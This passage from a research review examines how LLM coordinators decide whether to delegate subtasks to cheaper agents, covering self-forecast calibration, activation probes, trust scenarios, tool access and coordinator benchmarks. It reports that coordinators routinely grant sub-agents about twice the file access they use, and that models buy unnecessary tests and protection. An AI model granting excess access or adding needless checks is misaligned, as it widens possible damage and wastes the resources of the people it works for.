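The Brier score shows a similar pattern. It is the average squared difference between a forecast and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure), so lower is better. A model that always said 50% would score 0.25. On TBLite, GLM scored 0.21 and the two small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, so the small models' forecasts, taken at face value, were worse than always saying 50%. Neither the Brier score nor overconfidence separately measures how well the small models ranked the tasks.

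Suvarna and colleagues also examined where small models fall furthest behind, by ability instead of by kind of task. With one attempt per task on TBLite, Tmax succeeded 17.7 percentage points less often than GLM. When each model had 32 attempts and needed only one success, the gap shrank to 8 points. But small models had trouble recognising which attempt had worked. From 32 attempts by Qwen, GLM picked a successful one on 65% of tasks, Tmax on 55% and Qwen itself on 54%, compared with 42% for a random pick. A small worker may therefore be useful if it tries several times and the coordinator or a reliable test chooses the result.

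### Do models delegate the right tasks?

A model might use information about its own ability that its stated percentages don't reflect. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested this with the Delegate Game, in which a model never has to state a probability. The model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many correct answers as possible. Ackerman had already tested which questions each model could answer, so he could check whether it passed the ones it couldn't.

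Many models could forecast their own success to some extent, and more recent ones tended to do better. But after Ackerman removed the effect of surface features such as topic and length, the correlation between choosing to answer a question in the game and having got it right before was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were better than average at those. Some, especially OpenAI's, were reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record.

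To justify the trouble of choosing, a team should get more questions right than its better member would alone. Of the models, all from 2024 and 2025, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved this, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 points on factual ones. A coordinator with cheaper workers can be useful without meeting this standard, because the main aim is to save money.

In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) tested how an expression of doubt in a model's reasoning affects its use of a search tool. They interrupted the model's reasoning about a question just before it decided whether to answer or search, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let it continue. The reasoning before the inserted sentence was identical in both cases, so the difference in tool use measures the sentence's effect.

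Across nine open models and two sets of questions, inserting a sentence that expressed doubt led to more delegation than inserting one that expressed confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. In two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. The extra delegation was poorly targeted. In the median experiment with the open models, only 42% of the changed decisions were right, judged by whether the model could answer the question without help. That was 2 points better than making the same number of changes at random. Without any inserted sentence, the models delegated slightly more often on questions they would have got wrong, by a median of 5.6 points.

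A developer can therefore make a worker ask for help more often by changing a few words, but the worker will often ask when it doesn't need help. The experiment never ran the tool, so it doesn't show how much the final answers would have improved. It also doesn't show that doubts that arise in a model's own reasoning have the same effect as inserted ones.

### Training models to delegate

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained small models to choose between solving a question and delegating it. They first had each model attempt every training question five times. They labelled a mathematics question solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three were. The most successful method was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote a short rationale and a decision,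 and earned +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

Decisions were scored with macro F1, which gives equal weight to identifying the questions a model can solve and those it can't. A perfect score is 1. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science. The models trained this way could still solve about as many questions as before. By contrast, models that learned simply to copy the correct label kept on average only 34% of their problem-solving ability in mathematics and 20% in science.

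The training used only science questions, but it also helped on Python problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B chose to solve nearly all of 722 Python problems itself, although it got only 68% right on a single attempt. After training, it chose to solve 89% of the Python problems, and its macro F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.63.

In one test, Qwen3-4B answered some mathematics questions and passed the rest to a much larger model. The small model alone got 69% right and the large one 86%. Together they got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number of questions, chosen at random, went to the large model.

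Much of this skill may be recognising which kinds of question are hard. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the model's delegation decisions among questions from the same mathematics benchmark, macro F1 fell by only 3.4 to 9.6 points. Most of the score therefore came from how often the model delegated on each benchmark, and a smaller part came from distinguishing between questions within a benchmark.

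The labels also don't suit every use. A mathematics question that a model solves 30% of the time has an 83% chance of being labeled solvable, because only one of five attempts has to be right. A coordinator that pays for a single attempt would need stricter labels.

### Reading success from activations

A developer can also forecast a model's success without asking the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, like a router's simplest trained classifier, but it uses the activations at the end of the prompt instead of an embedding. These activations are available before the model writes anything.

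Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained such probes on mathematics and coding questions. In mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a formula that used only the words of the question. On coding problems, using the words alone sometimes worked nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.91 for the Qwen2.5-Coder-3B probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues also used the probes to choose among several models, and matched the accuracy of the best model on the MATH benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

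The probes worked less well for models that reasoned at length. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy in mathematics rose from 87% to 92%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 from the same activations at high effort, which suggests that they still contained the information, but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Agents' success may be even harder to forecast, because much of the information that determines it, such as the contents of a file or the result of a test, arrives after the probe has made its prediction.

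Probes also need access to the model's internals. A developer can read the activations of an open model running on their own machines, but companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide them. A probe is therefore more practical for an open worker than for a coordinator running on Claude or GPT. *LLM Router* (2026) gets around this by using an open model's activations to predict whether a closed model will succeed, though the developer still needs graded answers from the closed model for training. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that simple classifiers using the activations of one 7-billion-parameter model can compete with more complex routers. In both cases, the activations give a more informative description of the task but contain no information about the closed model's internal state.

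### The wording of the question

The studies asked models for forecasts differently. Barkan and colleagues warned them of costly mistakes, while Suvarna and colleagues asked only for a number. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) told models to think briefly about the number of steps and how they might fail. These differences make it risky to compare overconfidence figures across studies.

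Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested seven ways of asking for that confidence, such as asking for a "probability" or a "certainty", or for a number out of 10 or 100. Rewording this question changed the stated confidence more than rewording the task did. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), short remarks of praise or criticism at the start of a prompt raised the stated confidence of three small models and weakened its link to the probabilities they computed internally.

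A better prompt may lower a model's estimates without helping to separate good patches from bad. Kaddour and colleagues had agents review finished patches and estimate the probability that each was correct, and told some to look for bugs first. This lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate from 73% to 61%, closer to the true success rate of 35%. But the estimates fell by about 12 points for bad patches and 11 for good ones, so they separated the two no better than before. Adjusting the original estimates with a formula fitted to the results gave far better calibration than the new prompt. For Claude Opus 4.5, the bug-hunting prompt lowered estimates by 16 points for bad patches and 8 for good ones, and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, although that difference could be due to chance.

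Most of these forecasts were also about complete benchmark tasks with carefully written instructions. In practice, a worker would have to judge a subtask from a coordinator's brief, which might leave out the detail that makes it hard. A developer using such forecasts has to test them on the system's own subtasks and retest them after changing the prompt, because the same 80% threshold for predicted success may accept quite different subtasks when the wording changes.

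## Experiments on judging what another agent can do

Before handing over a subtask, a coordinator can ask the worker how likely it is to succeed, or it can make the estimate itself. Asking is worthwhile only if the worker can tell its easy tasks from its hard ones better than another model could. Small models are overconfident, but their estimates can still be useful because a developer can correct for overconfidence with past results.

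### Does a model know itself best?

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested whether a model can predict its own success better than another model can. They used two older models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and trained each to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether Llama or Qwen would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. They were also about equally good at predicting Qwen's results, so neither had an advantage in judging itself. However, Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked about as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two models were equally good at prediction than that either could identify the hard questions.

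When the predictors could also see the answer, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers. For judging finished work, using a stronger judge helped more than having a model judge its own answers.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) tested whether a model's activations predict its own correctness better than another model's activations do. The researchers trained probes to predict whether each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used those of a different model reading the same question. Over full sets of questions, using the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage.

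Shared failures could hide such an advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs that one model will fail also help to predict the other's result. Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes using a model's own activations now beat the best probes using another model's activations, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when the other models included a larger one. In mathematics they still had no advantage. A model's activations may contain some information about whether it remembers a fact that other models' activations lack, while any model can detect the difficulty of a calculation from the question.

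A coordinator could do little with such a small advantage. It doesn't know beforehand which questions two models will differ on, and even the better probes were weak on those questions. For Gemma-2-9B, the reported figures imply an AUROC of about 0.53 on those questions in a trivia test, compared with 0.75 on the full test.

Past results are easier to get than a worker's activations. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations and measured how closely the predictions followed the actual rates. Most of the evaluations concerned conduct, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, but one measured capability in different subjects. These are the correlations:

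| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, reading its own past results | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average measured results of other models | 0.53 | 0.83 |

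Models predicted themselves better after reading their own records, but an outside model made better use of the same records. The other models' average results were by far the best predictor of a model's capability, because largely the same subjects are hard for different models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in capability was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add little.

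A correlation doesn't measure a worker's overall success rate, though. Other models' results can show which subjects will be harder for a worker, but the coordinator needs the worker's own record to tell whether it will succeed at 50% or 90% of the tasks.

### Why a strong model may misjudge a weak one

Without a record, a coordinator has to rely on its general idea of what small models can do. If it sees at once that the invoice bug comes from the leap-year rule, it may not notice how a weaker model could go wrong while looking for the cause. Its idea of small models may also be out of date, because its training data can't cover workers released later.

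Teachers have a similar problem when they write exams for students who know much less than they do. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models, from Llama2-7B to GPT-5, to estimate how hard 4,183 exam questions were for students. The questions came from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, and the models saw the correct answers. The rank correlation between their estimates and the difficulty measured from real students' results averaged 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best, at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached only 0.34. Advanced models rated most questions as easier than they were and gave them all similar ratings.

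The researchers then told the models to answer the questions as a weak student would. Accuracy usually changed by less than a percentage point. GPT-5's score on the medical exam fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, and GPT-4o's rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. The prompts contained little about what a weak student gets wrong and no examples of real mistakes, which might have helped.

The difficulty ratings improved somewhat when Li, Chen and colleagues averaged each model's ratings over four prompts (one with no role, and one each for the role of a weak, average and strong student). The mean correlation rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to averaging out noise rather than to successful imitation of students, since the effect of any single role was erratic.

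The poor difficulty ratings for students may not carry over to small models, because small models resemble large ones more than they resemble students. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, 70% were each answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. In SAT mathematics, the figure was 32%. Small models tend to fail on the same questions as other models, so a coordinator could estimate difficulty better for them than for students. The agreement that Ashuach and colleagues found also supports this, but less strongly than it seems to, because two models that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of questions by chance.

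The failed role-play is more worrying for delegation, because a strong model could not perform badly on request. A coordinator that tries a subtask "as Haiku would" will probably do it well and conclude that Haiku can do it too, so it would learn more by letting Haiku try.

### Learning from a worker's record

A coordinator can use a record of another agent's past answers without training. Xiao and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to judge whether Gemma3-27B's answers were right. Showing it the five most similar past questions for each answer, with Gemma's answers and whether they were right, raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not improve with such examples.

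Training worked better. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models together, it judged Gemma's answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 for a copy trained on Gemma's record alone. It also did slightly better on Phi-3-mini, a model absent from its training data, than a copy trained on Phi's own record. On a different set of questions it still ranked answers well, but its probabilities were off by about 10 points on average until the researchers recalibrated them with 5% of the new data. A developer could therefore reuse much of the training from older workers' records when a new worker arrives, but would have to recalibrate for new kinds of task. These results all concern finished answers, so they apply more to checking a worker's report than to choosing the worker.

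For forecasts, Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, keeps a separate record for each agent, skill and context. A context combines the difficulty of a subtask (easy, medium or hard), whether it stands alone or depends on other steps, and whether it needs tools. Each record is a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers set its shape: *α*, which works like a count of successes, and *β*, a count of failures. The estimated success rate and its variance are

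*μ* = *α*/(*α* + *β*) and *u* = *αβ*/[(*α* + *β*)²(*α* + *β* + 1)].

A success adds 1 to *α* and a failure adds 1 to *β*. The earlier estimate (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) is the special case in which *α* and *β* both start at 1. Qiao starts from the agent's own claim, *c*, setting *α* = *κc* and *β* = *κ*(1 − *c*), where *κ* is the number of trials the claim counts for. The agent's score is *μ* − 0.5√*u*, so an agent with a short record scores lower than one with the same success rate and a long record.

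Suppose Haiku claims a 90% success rate at fixing bugs that involve several connected files, and the claim counts for two trials (Qiao gives no value for *κ*). Haiku then fails, succeeds and fails twice more:

| Evidence | *α* | *β* | Estimated rate | √*u* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| After one failure | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| After a success | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
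| After two more failures | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The prior has to be weak because, if the claim had counted as 20 trials, the estimated rate after the same four results would still be 0.79.

Now suppose Haiku has also succeeded at nine of ten fixes within a single file. Starting from the same claim, that record gives a score of 0.86. A coordinator that combined all fourteen results would score Haiku at 0.68 for every bug. Because that is below the earlier break-even point of 0.73, the coordinator would do all the fixes itself and lose the savings on the easy ones. With separate records, it gives Haiku the single-file fixes and does the rest itself.

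Comparing the score with the break-even point changes Qiao's rule, under which the coordinator delegates a subtask only if another agent's score exceeds the coordinator's own by more than 0.05. Qiao's rule selects the most reliable agent and ignores price, so a frontier coordinator following it would rarely delegate to a small model.

An agent that claims a success rate of exactly 100% also gets no penalty for thin evidence before its first job, because its *β* starts at zero, which makes its variance zero. One failure then cuts its estimated rate to 67%, but a developer who can't trust agents' claims should cap the claimed rates or start from other evidence. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) takes models' win rates on 30 types of task from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Those votes measure which answer people prefer, not which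 one is correct, and Gu did not test whether using them improves delegation.

Qiao first checked that the context matters. On 200 short programming problems, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved nearly the same share of the easy ones (91% and 90%), but Claude solved more of the hard ones (57%, compared with 38% for GPT-4o). A single coding score for each model would hide most of that difference.

In the main tests, Qiao compared separate records with a single record per skill. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 coding tasks, separate records raised the share solved from 22.3% to 31.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks with connected steps, where the share solved rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. With separate records but no penalty for thin evidence, the overall share was 26.5%. On GAIA, a set of research tasks that require tools, separate records raised accuracy from 38.1% to 44.2%.

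The reported GAIA results can't all be right, because the overall score and the scores for two of the three difficulty levels imply a score above 100% on the third. On SWE-bench Lite, the scores for the two kinds of task average about 30%, slightly below the reported total. In each test, all the agents ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and differed only in their roles. The tests therefore show at most that records can help to choose between roles, and don't cover the choice between a cheap model and an expensive one.

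Using twelve contexts instead of three on GAIA lowered accuracy from 44.2% to 39.5%, because each record then held fewer results. The method also depends on assigning each subtask to the right context. When Qiao assigned half of them to the wrong context on SWE-bench Lite, the system solved 21.8% of the tasks, slightly fewer than with one record per skill.

### Turning evidence into decisions

A coordinator can have a good record of another agent's performance and still use it poorly. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) built 324 scenarios in which a model makes three consecutive decisions about an imperfect partner. The prompt gives all the probabilities and prices, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at every step.

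In one scenario, the model must complete three jobs: a small one of type X, one of type Y and a large one of type X. For each type of job, the partner has a 70% chance of being good, with a 90% success rate, and a 30% chance of being weak, with a 30% success rate. Delegating to the partner is free, but a failure costs 4, 8 or 12, depending on the job. Using a backup that never fails costs 1.8, 2.6 or 3.5. After the first job, a software update has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's ability at X to good or weak with equal probability.

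Suppose the model delegates the first job and the partner succeeds. The chance that the partner is good at X rises from 0.70 to

0.70 × 0.90/(0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.875.

The possible update lowers it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The partner will succeed at the last job with probability 0.725 × 0.9 + 0.275 × 0.3 = 0.735. Delegating that job has an expected loss of 12 × 0.265 = 3.18, which is less than the backup's 3.5, so the model should delegate. If the partner had failed the first job, the same steps would give an expected loss of 5.88, and the model should use the backup. The result of the Y job doesn't affect the decision, because ability at Y is independent of ability at X.

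Delegating the first job is also worthwhile because the model learns about the partner. If it uses the backup instead, it learns nothing about the partner and should pay for the backup again on the last job. Its expected total is then 7.54, compared with 6.63 if it delegates first. Of the 0.91 difference, 0.68 comes from the first job itself and 0.23 from a better-informed choice on the last one.

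Across the whole set, the seven models differed widely:

| Model | All three decisions optimal | Bought a test when skipping was best (of 32) | Accepted a small cost to learn (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
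| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

DeepSeek and Qwen lost some of these points by giving answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

Most models changed their decisions in the right direction after a partner did well or badly, but many paid for too much protection. In one scenario, the cheapest sound policy was to keep the ordinary contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and a more expensive guarantee after a failure. The models also bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which had no expected benefit for later decisions, even before counting their price.

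Models found it harder to learn from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model could reserve the routes of two advisers at an expected cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser for 1.860. Relying on one shows whether that adviser is good, which lowers the expected total cost over three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes, for the small immediate saving. In seven pairs of closely matched scenarios, Sonnet paid for an explicit audit every time it was worthwhile but never chose the more informative division of work. A developer can avoid this weakness by scheduling trial handovers in the harness instead of leaving them to the coordinator.

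Chu and Huang also tried giving the models the exact probability that each partner was good or weak. In the 24 scenarios where they tested this, Luna corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones. Better estimates alone may therefore not help some coordinators much, and it may be safer to have a program compare the estimate with a break-even point than to ask the model to decide. The scenarios are easier than real coordination in one way, because the prompts supply probabilities that a real coordinator has to work out. Each model also ran each scenario only once.

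### "I may fail" and "another agent would do better"

Suppose a coordinator has a 40% chance of completing each of two subtasks. Another agent has a 90% chance of completing the first and a 40% chance of completing the second. Delegating the first raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points, while delegating the second gains nothing. The coordinator can't distinguish these cases by accurately forecasting its own failure, since that risk is the same for both. It needs to estimate both agents' success rates because the gain depends on the difference between them.

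Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, measured how far a forecast of failure goes towards predicting gain. They had one open model, gpt-oss-120b, work on 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four ways: answering directly, correcting itself repeatedly, working as a team of planner, executor and reviewer, and deliberating among several copies. After each direct answer, and without seeing its reasoning again, the model estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers then tested how well this one estimate predicted four different things:

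| Outcome to predict | Share of problems | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct answer is wrong | 43.4% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Some other method succeeds where it failed | 36.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| The planner team succeeds after both cheaper methods fail | 8.8% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Only deliberation succeeds | 4.2% | 0.76 | 0.10 |

Average precision is roughly the share of flagged problems that belong in the category, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Flagging at random would score about the same as the share of all problems that belong in the category. The estimate predicted well whether the direct answer was wrong and whether more work of some kind would help. But only about one in six of the problems it flagged for the planner team needed that team, which used more than eight times as many tokens as self-correction.

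Asking the model to choose a method worked no better. On 423 held-out problems, gpt-oss-120b solved 73.8% with the methods it chose, using an average of 71,300 tokens. Always using self-correction would have solved 78.5% with an average of 47,600. The researchers also tried a simpler rule: keep the direct method if the model's confidence before answering was at least 70 out of 100, and otherwise use self-correction. This rule solved 78.0% with an average of 45,000 tokens, much better than the model's own choices but hardly different from always using self-correction. Picking, in hindsight, the successful method that used the fewest tokens for each problem would have solved 92.4%.

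Even forecasts of failure were more reliable in some subjects than in others. On two sets of biology questions, gpt-oss-120b's AUROC for predicting its own errors was only 0.58 and 0.61, while another open model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 0.86 and 0.73.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues compared ways of organising one model, not different workers, and their more expensive methods were usually better. A coordinator that delegates to save money chooses a worker it expects to be weaker, so it has to predict where that worker will still succeed. The coordinator's confidence in its own ability is a poor substitute for that prediction. In Suvarna and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2 usually completed one task that Qwen3.5-9B never did. GLM's forecast of its own success on that task was fairly accurate, but it would not have helped predict Qwen's.

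## Tool access and published descriptions of agents

A worker's chance of success depends on its tools as well as its model, and a smaller model with extra tools can outperform a larger one. Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, gave open models 500 bug reports and requests from SWE-Bench and asked which functions needed changing, a search like the one for the invoice program's date function. A model passed if its first ten suggestions included every function changed by the developers' patch. The basic tools let it search for words, list folders and read files, and the full set added an index that finds code by meaning and a graph of how the program's parts connect.

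| Model | Basic tools | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 28.2% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% |

When both had basic tools, the 32-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 14-billion one. With the full set of tools, the 14-billion model beat the 32-billion model by 6.5 points when the larger model had only basic tools, and by 4 points when it had the full set too. Nearly all the benefit of the full set came from the index. On a larger group of 1,250 tasks, however, the 4-billion model with the full set still scored 4.6 points below the 32-billion model with basic tools.

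Bellam also tested fake versions of the index and graph that returned random code from the same project. Most models did about as well with these as with basic tools alone, so the real tools helped because of the information they returned. Two of the smaller models did worse, apparently because the random code misled them. In another test, Bellam put the right code among the results of a first search. The 1.7-billion-parameter model used it about a fifth as often as the 32-billion-parameter model, and the 4-billion-parameter model about three-fifths as often. A coordinator can't assume that a small worker will use everything a good tool returns.

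Tools matter even more when the answer isn't in the model's training data. In *Glasseek* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained to search the web scored 49% on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet note in *DeepStress* (2026) that models can't answer the questions in a related set, BrowseComp-Plus, without supporting documents. A much larger model without a search tool would probably get very few right.

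Search can also make a capable agent perform worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports a small test in which four models estimated statistics on subjects such as pay, health and personality. Web search raised the median error of a Claude Sonnet model by 140% and that of a Gemini Pro model by 77%. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, seemed to improve, and that change could have been due to chance.

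### Too many tools

*SAGE* (Strehlow, Küster and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles requests with 102 tools for a smart office, a warehouse and a music player. The paper reports that smaller open models can have difficulty picking the right tool as the number of tools grows. One of the system's designs therefore divides the tools among agents, and a coordinator sends each agent only its part of the request. In tests with GPT-4o mini, this design used the fewest tokens but gave the worst answers. On requests that needed several tools, it scored 3.71 out of 5, compared with 4.20 for a single model given every tool. One possible reason is that the coordinator was given only the names of the agents and tools, without descriptions. The tests didn't vary the number of tools, so they don't measure how much a long list reduces a small model's performance.

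*TimeART* (2026) measured how the number of available tools affects a model's score on questions about time series. Qwen3 8B scored 43.5% with five tools and 40.3% with 21. A model trained on the same tools improved from 48.5% with five to 57.1% with 21. Tools with similar functions are a particular problem, according to earlier studies cited in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026).

Long tool lists are also expensive. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that the descriptions of 120 networking tools took up more than 166,000 tokens for some Qwen models, and 56,000 with a more efficient tokeniser. As the list grew, the share of requests on which the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. On Haiku, a 166,000-token list alone would put every request over the 100,000-token limit, above which all prices are five times as high.

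A coordinator or a separate program can shorten the list of tools before the worker receives it. In *TRACER* (2026), a program chose five of 128 tools for each step, and three of the four models picked the right tool more often than with the full list. On a set of banking tasks, though, two of the four did better with all the tools. Removing irrelevant tools makes the choice easier, but a worker that lacks a necessary tool is almost certain to fail.

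### Benchmarks for coordinators

*CLAWARENA-TEAM* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a coordinator equips its sub-agents. The benchmark has 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering, with 258 rounds of questions in total. New or corrected files arrive before some rounds and change the answers. The coordinator can read only text and can open only some of the folders, so it has to create sub-agents for the rest. For each one, it chooses a model, a set of tools and the files the sub-agent may open. Every coordinator chooses from the same three models: one for text, one that also handles images and video, and a smaller one that also handles audio.

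Programs check the answers, and the overall score is

*T* × (*U* + *R* + *F* + *M*)/4,

where *T* is the share of rounds completed correctly, *U* the share of granted tools that the sub-agents used, and *F* the share of granted files that they opened. *R* falls when a sub-agent that should only read gets a tool that can change files. *M* falls when a sub-agent created for images or audio never opens any. For Claude Fable 5, the calculation is 0.744 × (0.764 + 0.988 + 0.492 + 0.979)/4 = 0.60, the best result of the twelve models.

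| Coordinator | Rounds correct | Granted tools used | Granted files opened | Overall score | Coordinator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 76.4% | 49.2% | 60.0 | $92.80 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 69.8% | 45.7% | 53.8 | $23.70 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 79.9% | 47.5% | 51.0 | $43.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.3% | 67.4% | 44.4% | 50.4 | $22.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 73.9% | 46.3% | 46.4 | $1.70 |
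| GLM-4.7 Flash | 34.5% | 22.4% | 11.7% | 15.3 | $0.80 |

Ten of the twelve models scored between 43.9 and 53.8. Their most common fault was giving sub-agents too much access. Even the best coordinators gave access to about twice as many files as the sub-agents opened, and the extra access didn't raise the share of correct answers. It also lets a faulty sub-agent do more damage, and irrelevant files can fill up its context.

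Some coordinators also failed to delegate when they should have. In one scenario, a written transcript misstated a humidity reading that was correct in the audio recording. A coordinator relied on the transcript instead of sending the recording to the audio worker. Others noticed a correction in a new file but never updated the document they had already written.

The scores for access are hard to interpret, because a sub-agent looking for the date function may need permission to search the whole project even if it opens only a dozen files. The scoring for choosing between text, image and audio workers is lenient. Eleven of the twelve models scored above 92%, but a coordinator automatically gets full marks for choosing a text worker, so it loses nothing on this measure by never using the others. Since the workers differ mainly in what they can read, the benchmark doesn't test whether a coordinator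 can tell which subtasks a cheap model can complete.

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, come closer to that question. Their coordinators choose among six cheap models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using a short description of each written from public information. The coordinators can't use tools or answer the task themselves. There are eight kinds of task with 50 examples each:

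- dividing work: competition mathematics, downloading the right versions of files, and answering questions about long sets of documents
- choosing helpers: reviewing papers from several angles, finding the cause of software failures, and a treasure hunt on a hidden map
- combining results: writing long surveys, and filling in tables from web searches

Each kind of task has its own score out of 100. GPT-5.4 had the best average, 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Seven of the other eight coordinators scored between 33 and 41. The tasks meant to test the choice of helpers were either fairly easy or extremely hard. Nine of the ten coordinators scored above 65 on reviewing papers, but none scored above 10 on software failures or above 11 on the treasure hunt. Scores that close to zero provide little evidence of how well a coordinator chose its helpers.

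A language model also graded how the coordinators worked, and it gave lower marks for combining results than for dividing or assigning the work. The grader's instructions list typical delegation errors, such as giving a helper a vague role, ignoring the model descriptions or assigning a subtask too broad for one helper. Gao and colleagues don't count how often each error happened.

They also tested whether better descriptions would help. They used records of earlier runs to write new model cards describing what each helper had done well and badly, along with one set of notes on planning and another on tactics. GPT-5.4's score on software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4 with all of this material. Leaving out the new model cards lowered its average over four kinds of task by 2.5 points, more than leaving out either set of notes. The differences are small, and the material came from runs on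 the same benchmark, so it may help less on new work. Still, the results suggest that a coordinator chooses better from a record of what helpers have done than from their public descriptions.

### What a published description contains

When a coordinator uses agents or tools that someone else runs, it may have only a published description of them. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in 2025, is a standard way for agents to find and call each other. Each agent's provider publishes an agent card, a file that other programs can read at a fixed web address. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists 14 fields in the card, eight of them required. The required fields include the agent's name and description, where to call it, what kinds of input and output it handles, and a list of skills. Each skill has a name, a description and optional examples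 of requests. The optional fields include the provider, the login method and a digital signature.

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) serves a similar purpose for tools. An MCP schema gives a tool's name, description, and input and output types. For example, a tool that runs the invoice program's tests might take a folder name and return a text log.

A coordinator can learn from either format how to make a call, but not how often the call succeeds. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that neither has a field for a success rate, the conditions under which it drops, the evidence behind it or the date when it should be retested. A provider can put a figure such as "94.7% accuracy" in the description, but neither format requires evidence for it.

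### The market for lemons

Mittal argues that these gaps could drive reliable agents out of an open market. The argument comes from the economist George Akerlof, who in 1970 described how sellers of bad used cars ("lemons") can ruin the market for good ones.

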